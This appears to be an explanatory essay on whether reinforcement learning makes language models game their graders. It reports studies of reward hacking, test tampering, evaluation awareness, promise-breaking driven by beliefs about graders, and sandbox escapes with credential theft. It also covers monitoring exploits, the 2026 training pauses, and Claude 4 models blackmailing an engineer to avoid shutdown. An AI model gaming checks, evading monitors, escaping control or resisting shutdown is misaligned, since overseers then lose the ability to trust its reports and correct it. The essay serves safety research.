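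In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can act on facts of this kind. They fine-tuned base models, including the largest GPT-3, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question.

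When the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 behaved like the right chatbot at most 6% of the time, not clearly better than its 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, it reached 17%, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Models had more trouble combining facts from two documents, for example that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time.

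Berglund and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Meta's LLaMA-7B, another base model, to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment, plus 10 if the review was in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Copies already trained on text about Pangolin soon learned to exploit this loophole, and after 500 updates they answered in German 88% of the time. Control copies without that training never did. Their average reward levelled off at 0.94, compared with 9.16 for the copies with that training.

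The reward was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the documents they were trained on. The descriptions made German answers frequent enough for reinforcement learning to reward, which then made them habitual. Afterwards, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The experiment follows the same models through reinforcement learning and shows both an ability to use facts from training and a disposition that developed from that ability. However, it is a toy case, with documents written for the experiment. Berglund and colleagues thought that base models of the time had at best a weak awareness of their own situation.

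Reinforcement learning can add more specific knowledge of what particular graders reward and where they are easy to fool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic could tell from the activations of its model Claude Fable 5 whether a training task was easier or harder to game, and that this distinction grew during training. This suggests that training added such knowledge, but it does not show how much the model knew about graders in general before reinforcement learning began.

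### Recognising when an overseer is judging

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested for this ability in two sizes of Olmo 3, a model family with public versions from each stage of training. The stages after pretraining are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final reasoning stage called Think, which includes reinforcement learning. Few other studies follow the same model from pretraining onwards.

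Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt to get a direction, then used that direction to classify new text as ordinary conversation or a test.

This direction already separated real conversations from test questions in the base models. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The base models' directions differed noticeably from those of the three later stages, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, where 1 means that two directions are the same. The directions from the later stages were almost identical to one another, with a similarity of at least 0.998, so reinforcement learning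 hardly changed this internal distinction. But test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style, so separating the two does not prove that a model recognises a test as a test.

The researchers also asked each version questions that test honesty. Another model read 3,000 answers from each version and looked for signs that the version thought it was being tested. In the table, signs are "clear" if the version explicitly says it is being tested or changes its strategy because it thinks so.

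| Training stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, clear sign | 32B, any sign | 32B, clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, and nearly all of it was in weak or ambiguous hints. Clear signs were slightly more common in the base models, but appeared in only 10 answers from the smaller one and 16 from the larger. These figures measure a model's disposition to mention tests unprompted.

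Later training may have changed how the internal distinction affects what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side, the models wrote more about being in a test, and the effect grew stronger at each stage of training. The base model may already have made the distinction without using it much.

Mentions of tests increased much more in OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses an early and a late version of the model from the same stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would deceive people or break rules, the early version's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 2% of cases and the late version's in 20.6%. The training tasks did not include tests of this kind. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI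 had published this finding in September 2025.

The model's ability to recognise tests apparently changed much less. When researchers asked the early and late versions to tell records of real conversations from records of tests, the late version was not significantly better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training changed the model's disposition rather than its ability. Their evidence fits this well, but the early version had already gone through some reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show what o3's base model could do.

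### Working out what the overseer will reward

Base models can reason about rewards, but they seldom do so unless led to. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's pretrained models tasks that encouraged them to exaggerate or mislead, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The prompt included worked examples without any gaming and a statement that nobody overseeing the models would see their notes. The largest model reasoned about maximising reward in 0.5% of its notes, and a base model for Claude Haiku did so in 0.1%.

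The researchers then trained the models to predict the text of invented documents that described Claude as prone to gaming its rewards but gave no examples of it doing so. Reasoning about reward rose to 7.3% in the largest model and 4.5% in the Haiku model. The share of responses that gamed the task also rose, from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model and from 4.1% to 7.2% in the Haiku model. No reinforcement learning took place between these measurements, so prediction training alone made the behaviour more common.

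Documents describing Claude as always following its users' intentions lowered the largest model's gaming rate to 3.5% but raised the rate at which it reasoned about reward to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents said that following users' intentions is the best way to earn reward.

All these figures measure disposition, since they record how often a model did something in ordinary sampling. They are also imprecise because some criteria for gaming were vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language. Even so, the rise in reasoning about reward suggests that these models had the necessary ability before any reinforcement learning.

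Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or supervision that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In the o3 run, metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning, on difficult engineering tasks as well as on alignment tests. The late version of the model speculated about hidden tests, about programs that might scan its answer for keywords, and about which choice would earn the highest reward. It also searched its working environment for a grading program more often. In one scenario about falsifying records, metagaming increased steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning cannot explain the increase there.

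The model's reasoning also depended on what its score would lead to. The researchers gave it two versions of a question-answering test, one saying that a high score would prevent its deployment and the other saying that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the high-score version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If training had merely taught it to repeat phrases about evaluations, the increase should have appeared in both versions.

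Reinforcement learning can encourage this habit even if the model never cheats. Thinking about possible hidden tests may lead the model to write more careful code, and GRPO reinforces whatever is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. OpenAI has not published o3's algorithm, but other methods that reward success should have a similar effect. This would explain why Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw metagaming increase even though successful gaming remained very rare in the training tasks.

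A model that reasons more about its overseer does not necessarily reason more accurately. It may correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. None of these studies measured whether later versions of a model predicted graders' verdicts more accurately, so reinforcement learning may have improved this ability or only made models use it more.

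Written reasoning also doesn't show everything a model computes. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in the model's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Some of the increase in o3's written reasoning could therefore come from o3 writing down more of what it used to leave out.

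### Acting on it

If a grader rewards exactly what developers intend, you can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is following the grader or the developers' intent. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

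Both copies then received a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could only finish the task by using it. For an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

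The late version already broke its promise nearly as often before it saw any of these documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did little to make it less honest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. Its honesty had come to depend on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

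Højmark and colleagues also ran a broader version with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on simple Python problems and on the task with the promise, but results were mixed on two other main tests. The researchers checked whether the later versions had absorbed the documents better, but this could not account for the results.

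This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more disposed to follow its grader, because it compares versions from a single run and changes only their beliefs. Its main limitation is again the starting point. Even the earliest version had been through some reinforcement learning and already had a high rate of broken promises (40%), so the experiment doesn't show where the disposition began.

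Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In one of their eight evaluations, the model has to complete tasks from several files, but the file for an article it must summarize is empty. The prompt explains that the grading program checks only the format of the answers. A model games this evaluation if it invents a summary instead of reporting the problem. In another evaluation, one of a program's tests expects a wrong result, and a model games the evaluation by writing code that passes that test anyway.

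The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding tests but rose by 43% in the others. Many of the models' training tasks involved code, so the models may have learned similar tricks during training or become more persistent at making tests pass.

These figures reflect both the models' ability to game a test and their disposition to do so. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tests to game them, so part of the increase came from greater competence. The earlier models had also generally had further training after pretraining. The smallest increase was in the Olmo pair, whose earlier version had learned by imitating two models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. It may have picked up some of their habits along with their reasoning.

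Whether reinforcement learning makes gaming common also depends on whether the model finds a way to do it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could win a number game by solving the puzzle or by tampering with its files. The paper reports that an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone, doing so in about 60% of cases at its peak. A 7-billion-parameter model needed additional supervised fine-tuning before it learned to tamper, but then reached about 96%. The fine-tuning influenced the kind of gaming as well as its frequency. The smaller model usually changed the target number to one it could make, while the larger one always changed the program that checked the answer.

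*SimHack* (2026) shows that gaming did not always take over sooner in models that gamed more often before training. With the same starting model, changing the order of the training tasks, the number of sampled answers or the size of each update could greatly change when gaming took over. A model's tendency to game before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to its tendency afterwards.

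### Keeping it up over a long task

To game its overseer in a long task, a model has to find an exploit and then keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with Wordle, a word-guessing game, which the models could win by finding a hidden solution. Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered its earlier games within a series. Models often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

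The test did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which stage of training produced this persistence. Pretraining may be partly responsible. A model trained to predict text learns to continue patterns, so it may repeat a trick when given a record of earlier games won with it. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the same habit if the trick earned rewards.

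As in the five-step example, small gains in reliability at each step make a model much more likely to complete the whole plan. A model with a 95% chance of staying with a 50-step plan at each step would complete it about 8% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would complete it about 61% of the time. An agent could therefore gain the practical ability to game an overseer over a long task without learning any new step.

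In August 2026, the testing organisation METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. We cannot tell from one incident which stage of training led to this behaviour.

Gaming can also be followed by other misbehaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that rewarding gaming can make sabotage and deception more frequent. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a Claude model that learned to game its rewards and then misbehaved more broadly, in ways its starting version never had. These are changes in disposition. The starting version may still have been capable of behaviour it never showed in tests, just as a model can fail a mathematics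 problem 128 times and still have a small chance of solving it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the model from the o3 run some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests and found no misaligned answers. The results may differ because successful gaming remained very rare during the run. If so, thinking more about graders does not by itself cause the broader misbehaviour.

### How pretraining text affects disposition

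Pretraining can influence how a model is disposed to use its abilities, so that disposition doesn't come only from reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

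The researchers then gave each model situations in which it was an AI assistant and had to choose between two actions. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

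| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new situations, while the small effect of text about bad behaviour did not. Much of the difference remained after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text then made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra text about good behaviour. The model given extra text about bad behaviour ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so later training can reverse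 an effect seen in a base model.

These questions measure disposition in a weak sense. They cover deception and power-seeking as well as gaming tests, and choosing an answer is much easier than acting on it over a long task. The later training also did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which might have made the differences larger or smaller.

One experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They took models trained on documents about Claude gaming its rewards and gave them supervised training to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reasoning about reward. The researchers then used a simple form of reinforcement learning to encourage gaming in these models and in others that had not been trained on the documents. Gaming increased in all of them, but reasoning about reward became much more common in those that had. The text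 a model is trained on can thus affect what reinforcement learning brings out, even when the model's earlier behaviour shows little sign of it.

More realistic later training mostly removed the serious effects of the documents. Attempts to tamper with a test fell to zero or nearly zero, though small increases in milder gaming sometimes remained.

### Sampling a base model thousands of times

Researchers have repeatedly tested base models on ordinary benchmarks with many attempts per task, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) again found that they catch up with their further-trained versions. No one appears to have published a similar test for gaming an overseer, in which a model that has only been pretrained gets hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. Existing studies mostly report how often a model games an overseer in one or a few attempts, which is weak evidence of what it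 could do with many more.

The closest evidence is another result from Hu and colleagues, who gave a Haiku model simple Python problems together with the program that would grade its answers. The program had a flaw, described in the code's comments, that let an answer replace the test. The model had been through pretraining and a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. It tried to replace the test in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

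If every answer had the same 0.02% chance of including an attempt to game the overseer, a sample of 1,024 answers would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one attempt, and reaching 95% would take about 15,000 answers. A test that samples 128 or 256 answers would usually miss the behaviour. Reinforcement learning samples far more. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers, and at the same rate about 1,000 of them would have included an attempt. If only one in a hundred of those attempts had worked, training would still have had about ten successes to reinforce.

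A large-scale test would also have to distinguish gaming a grader from merely writing about it, a problem that does not arise in mathematics. A base model imitates many kinds of text, including stories about scheming machines, so it may write about fooling a grader because the prompt resembles the start of such a story. Researchers would have to check whether the model's actions changed the grader's verdict, and whether those actions changed when the prompt described a different grader. They could then repeat the test on the model after reinforcement learning and compare, for each version, how many tasks it gamed at least once over repeated attempts with how often it did so in a single attempt.

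## Whether restricting reinforcement learning would stop models gaming their overseers

Base models already contain a good deal of information about how overseers judge, and reinforcement learning makes models use it more often. The effect of restricting reinforcement learning depends on whether it only strengthens skills the base model already has, builds new ones, or can do either.

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, restricting this training would not remove the ability to game an overseer. It could only make models use that ability less often. A model that occasionally tampers with a test would still do so, and users could make it tamper more often with a suitable prompt or some fine-tuning.

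If reinforcement learning builds new skills, restricting it could prevent models from learning some gaming strategies. A base model may be able to find a grading program, edit a file and write a misleading report, but almost never do all three in the right order during a long task. Training might combine these steps into a reliable routine, as it did with text functions in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Without that training, models might be limited to short and clumsy gaming. This is the strongest argument for a restriction, but it applies only to long strategies, and some gaming takes a single decision, such as leaving a rating link out of a message to an angry customer.

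If the effect of reinforcement learning on gaming depends on the starting model and the tasks, the choice of tasks and graders matters more than the amount of training. Training on a few dozen tasks with faulty graders could make gaming a habit, while training on a million tasks with a grader the model cannot fool would never reward it.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this last view best. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments (sets of tasks with their tools and graders), choosing ones where cheating could earn rewards. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted computer system, stole credentials and attacked other organisations to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), several released Claude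 models misbehaved less in the same simulations, though they were also trained with reinforcement learning. The use of reinforcement learning can't explain the difference by itself. Faulty graders may not explain all of it either, since the released models were also trained against misbehaviour.

The model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond its current task.

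### Why making gaming rarer can matter

Even if the sharpening view is right and the base model can already game its overseer, restricting reinforcement learning could still matter, because training could make the model do so more often. Suppose a model handles a million tasks. If it games its overseer in 1 task out of 10,000, that makes about 100 cases. If training raises the rate to 1 in 100, there are about 10,000 cases, although the model has gained no new ability.

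The difference is larger for plans with many steps. Suppose a plan takes 20 decisions, and the model makes each one in the plan's favour with probability 0.5. It completes the whole plan with probability

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability of each decision to 0.95, the model completes the plan with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36% of the time. Over a thousand tasks, the first model has about a 0.1% chance of completing the plan even once, while the second completes it about 360 times. Sharpening can therefore decide whether a model ever carries out a plan.

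This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, which they probably aren't. A model's earlier steps are part of the text it continues from, so starting a plan may make it more likely to go on. If the base model takes the first step 50% of the time but each later step 95% of the time, it already completes the plan 19% of the time, and raising the first step's probability to 95% only about doubles that. So how much a restriction would help depends on how often base models abandon such plans after starting them, which researchers would have to measure.

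Low odds also offer less protection the more a model is used. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding each time, a model that gets a million independent opportunities has about a 63% chance of completing it at least once. That risk may be acceptable if the result is an inflated report, but not if it is a successful attack on another company.

### The case for relying on imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the source of a model's abilities affects how it will misbehave. Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that most of what language models can do comes from imitation, by which he means pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. He measures each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit doubles the chance of success. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of doing a task from practically nothing to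 0.1%, which adds 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which adds about 10 bits.

By this measure, the training in the 20-decision example also adds little. It makes the plan about 376,000 times as likely, or between 18 and 19 doublings. Byrnes accepts that a small number of bits can make a huge practical difference. In the comments on his post, he considers a 20-step task in which a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. The base model would never finish the task in any practical number of attempts, but it would often finish if training raised its success rate on each step to 95%. He would not call this a "genuinely new solution pathway". For someone worried about gaming, that label matters less than the fact that the trained model can often finish a task it previously could not.

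Byrnes argues that imitation makes models behave like people, faults included, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, however ruthless. Models get some niceness from imitation, and he expects more reinforcement learning to dilute it. Imitation doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. He gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which by his account had no reinforcement learning and still misbehaved badly, but in a recognisably human way. He worries that models already show ruthless misbehaviour when, he estimates, so little of what they have learned comes from reinforcement learning.

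One commenter objected that the number of bits is a poor measure of danger. Learning which pastry a bakery is famous for takes information but has nothing to do with a model's goals, while a change to its goals could take very little information and matter far more. The commenter also saw no reason to think the niceness would fade slowly. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, the same prediction can lead it to act. He agreed that he could not calculate from first principles how fast the niceness would fade.

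Experiments at Anthropic suggest that dilution is not inevitable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) improved a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning and found the improvement lasted through it. Behaviour even got better during reinforcement learning in the comparison run, which started without that improvement. But Anthropic's training includes rewards for harmless behaviour, so these results don't show what would happen if every reward were for finishing a task.

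### Using a model only to predict

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a more detailed proposal for avoiding dangerous training objectives. They suggest treating a language model as a predictor of the world and giving it text that makes a useful continuation likely. For example, the text might describe a researcher starting a project, and the model would predict what the researcher had written a year later. They think this is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they think training is more likely to produce a model that pursues it than one that pursues a more complicated goal.

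They also warn that the most likely author of a brilliant research paper might be another AI system, perhaps a malicious one, and an accurate predictor would then write what that system would write. Weaker models pose the same danger, since a model imitating a malicious system is untrustworthy even if it is less clever than the original.

Hubinger and colleagues' proposal allows for reinforcement learning, which they count as one way of conditioning a model if training includes a KL penalty. Conditioning means getting the model's predictions on the assumption that something is true. With the penalty, ideal training only reweights the base model's answers according to their rewards. They are less sure that models trained in practice on human feedback still behave as predictors.

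Conditioning doesn't rule out gaming, because developers can only condition on what someone would observe, which may differ from what is true. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. If a model predicts that the camera will still show the diamond tomorrow, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, the answers that pass a test include both good answers and bad ones that only appear good.

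The proportion of passing answers that are cheats depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a base model fools a checker in 1 answer out of 10,000. If it solves a task honestly once in 20 attempts, about 0.2% of its passing answers are cheats, but if it solves the task honestly once in 100,000 attempts, 91% are. Anyone who keeps only the passing answers to such a hard task will therefore collect mostly cheats, even without reinforcement learning. This may help explain why Anthropic found that tasks which are impossible without cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

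### What a restriction would have to cover

A complete ban on reinforcement learning would be hard to define. *RL in Name Only* argues that language-model training is usually described as reinforcement learning under assumptions so simple that reinforcement learning's special methods are hardly necessary. A developer could obey a ban and still use rejection fine-tuning, which also makes rewarded answers more common. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, an essay on AI safety research, calls the line between imitation and reinforcement learning "blurrier" than its author had thought.

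A developer could also leave the model unchanged, sample 100 answers to each question and use the one that the grader scores highest. If the model games the grader in 1 answer out of 10,000, and gamed answers always score above honest ones, the chosen answer will be gamed about 1% of the time. This is the same hundredfold increase as in the first calculation, but without any training. To prevent it, a restriction would have to cover every use of a grader to select outputs.

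A weaker policy would limit reinforcement learning, with fewer steps or a larger penalty for moving away from the base model. This could stop a habit from becoming dominant, but the amount of training that is useful may be close to the amount that is harmful. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that were prone to tampering with the puzzle files learned to do so within 100 steps. A limit on steps would also prevent useful learning that comes late. On robot-factory puzzles, for example, success came suddenly after hundreds of steps with almost none.

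Another policy would forbid only rewards from graders that a model can fool. This would target the cause of the problem and keep most of the benefits of reinforcement learning, but developers would have to find a grader's flaws before the model does. They can tolerate missing some, because models do not always exploit a flaw. *Countdown-Code* trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with the flawed checker, and only two learned to exploit it, while the others got better at the puzzles.

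### Copying a model that cheats

Developers could replace reinforcement learning with imitation, but imitation requires examples. Human experts can write these, but that is expensive. Developers often have a stronger model produce them instead, and this distillation can widen a small model's coverage more than reinforcement learning does. But if the stronger model learned to game its rewards, models trained on its examples may learn to do the same.

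*Countdown-Code* shows how easily this can happen. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained with reinforcement learning, and followed common practice by keeping every solution that passed the tests. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept were cheats. Filtering by test results could not remove them because the cheats were written to pass the tests.

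Smaller models fine-tuned on these solutions almost never cheated at first. During reinforcement learning, several started cheating, and the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the 7-billion-parameter model, cheating stayed near zero.

So the models rarely cheated after imitation alone, but they cheated enough for later training to amplify it. A developer who tested them after fine-tuning would have seen little cheating. The effect varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

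The cheating also spread beyond the puzzles. The researchers tested some of the models on HumanEval's Python problems and used another model to look for cheating among the solutions that passed the visible tests. For one Qwen2.5 coding model, the share of cheats rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after both stages. The models could not use the same trick here and instead often wrote the expected outputs directly into their code, which suggests they had learned a general tendency to exploit tests.

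Byrnes counts it as reinforcement learning when a model is fine-tuned on the reasoning of another model that was trained by reinforcement learning, even though the first model only imitates the second. A restriction on reinforcement learning would need a similar rule. Otherwise a company could do no reinforcement learning of its own and still copy the behavior of a competitor's model that was trained with it.

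### What a ban would remove

Developers also use reinforcement learning to discourage gaming and other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes improving the company's reward models to detect and penalise unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Anthropic reports that environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

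A ban would remove beneficial training along with the harmful kind, such as the training that Kutasov and colleagues tested. Anthropic's earlier harmlessness training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while models increasingly worked as agents with tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to the training environments and made the instructions more varied. The tools were of no use for the requests, but training with these changes still made models substantially less likely to take harmful actions in tests that gave them goals and tools.

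Developers can replace some reinforcement learning with imitation, by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), said that imitation worked nearly as well for making models useful. But that was before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced large gains on reasoning, so developers would lose more by giving up reinforcement learning now.

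Rewards for good behaviour can also be gamed, so they need the same checks as other rewards. Anthropic rewarded honesty while training Claude Mythos Preview, and the model learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted parts of their reinforcement learning in 2026, after their models entered real computer systems without permission during security evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the restrictions, points out that neither company paused reinforcement learning fully.

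In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

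Other training resumed with stricter monitoring. For its more capable models, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Programs examine the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive an alert about a serious breach and cannot rule it out within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

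A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access. Outside testers METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its safeguards in regular use, but they had not verified this.

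Anthropic had begun restricting its training before the summer. In February, it noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments that had caused it. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to rebuild the system that managed them. During that month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and exploitable rewards, and used them again only after fixing them.

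After its own incidents came to light in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. It built a detector that identifies and blocks attempts to escape, and adapted it for training so that models would not be rewarded for evading it. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the detector was ready.

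We can't learn from these pauses whether less reinforcement learning leads to less gaming, because both companies used the time to improve security, monitoring and graders, and then resumed training. The pauses do show how hard it is to allow only reliable graders. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments. In a September report on the incidents, it added that its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

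### Asking for the cheating

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the instructions. During training, the prompt tells the model to exploit the flaw, and developers remove this instruction before using the model. A model rewarded for tampering with tests under an ordinary prompt may learn to tamper whenever it sees a test. If the prompt asked for tampering, the model can instead learn to tamper when asked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the connection between the flawed rewards and the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

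*Countdown-Code* compared it with other remedies, using the 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from o4-mini's solutions. Those solutions included the cheats in every row of the table except the last, for which the cheats were removed before the model learned from them.

| Change to training | Cheating | Honest success on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Under 20% | Fell to zero |
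| Milder instruction not to tamper | Under 20% | About 40% |
| Smaller reward when a program detects tampering | Under 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Inoculation prompting | Nearly none once the instruction was removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Cheats removed from the examples | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

Inoculation reduced cheating but also lowered honest performance somewhat, at least in this model. Removing the bad examples worked best on both measures. This requires a reliable way to recognise cheating, but developers only have to check a fixed set of examples once. Reducing the reward for tampering requires a detector throughout training. Detection was easy here because every cheat involved changing a file. A misleading report or a missing rating link would be much harder to detect.

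Inoculation does not remove the ability to cheat, and the model still practises cheating during training, so it may cheat if a user asks it to. Qi and colleagues recommend searching for faulty environments and monitoring what models do in training, with inoculation as protection against the flaws that developers miss. Byrnes also expects inoculation to reduce the damage from reinforcement learning, but not to reverse the overall trend.

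*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a related method that labels training tasks with the kind of evaluation they receive. This method tries to teach the model how its behaviour should change under better evaluation, whereas inoculation tries to keep flawed feedback from affecting ordinary behaviour. The paper tests the method only in two small experiments meant as a first demonstration.

### Changing what models read

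Developers can also try to change a model's disposition before reinforcement learning begins. Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems during pretraining, and the resulting models made far fewer bad choices on multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar with already pretrained Claude models and tested how they behaved as agents.

Kutasov and colleagues started with fictional scenarios in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than rewards that accidentally encouraged such behaviour. The training had not covered situations of this kind, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had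 a name other than Claude. If they are right about the cause, less reinforcement learning would not have prevented the blackmail.
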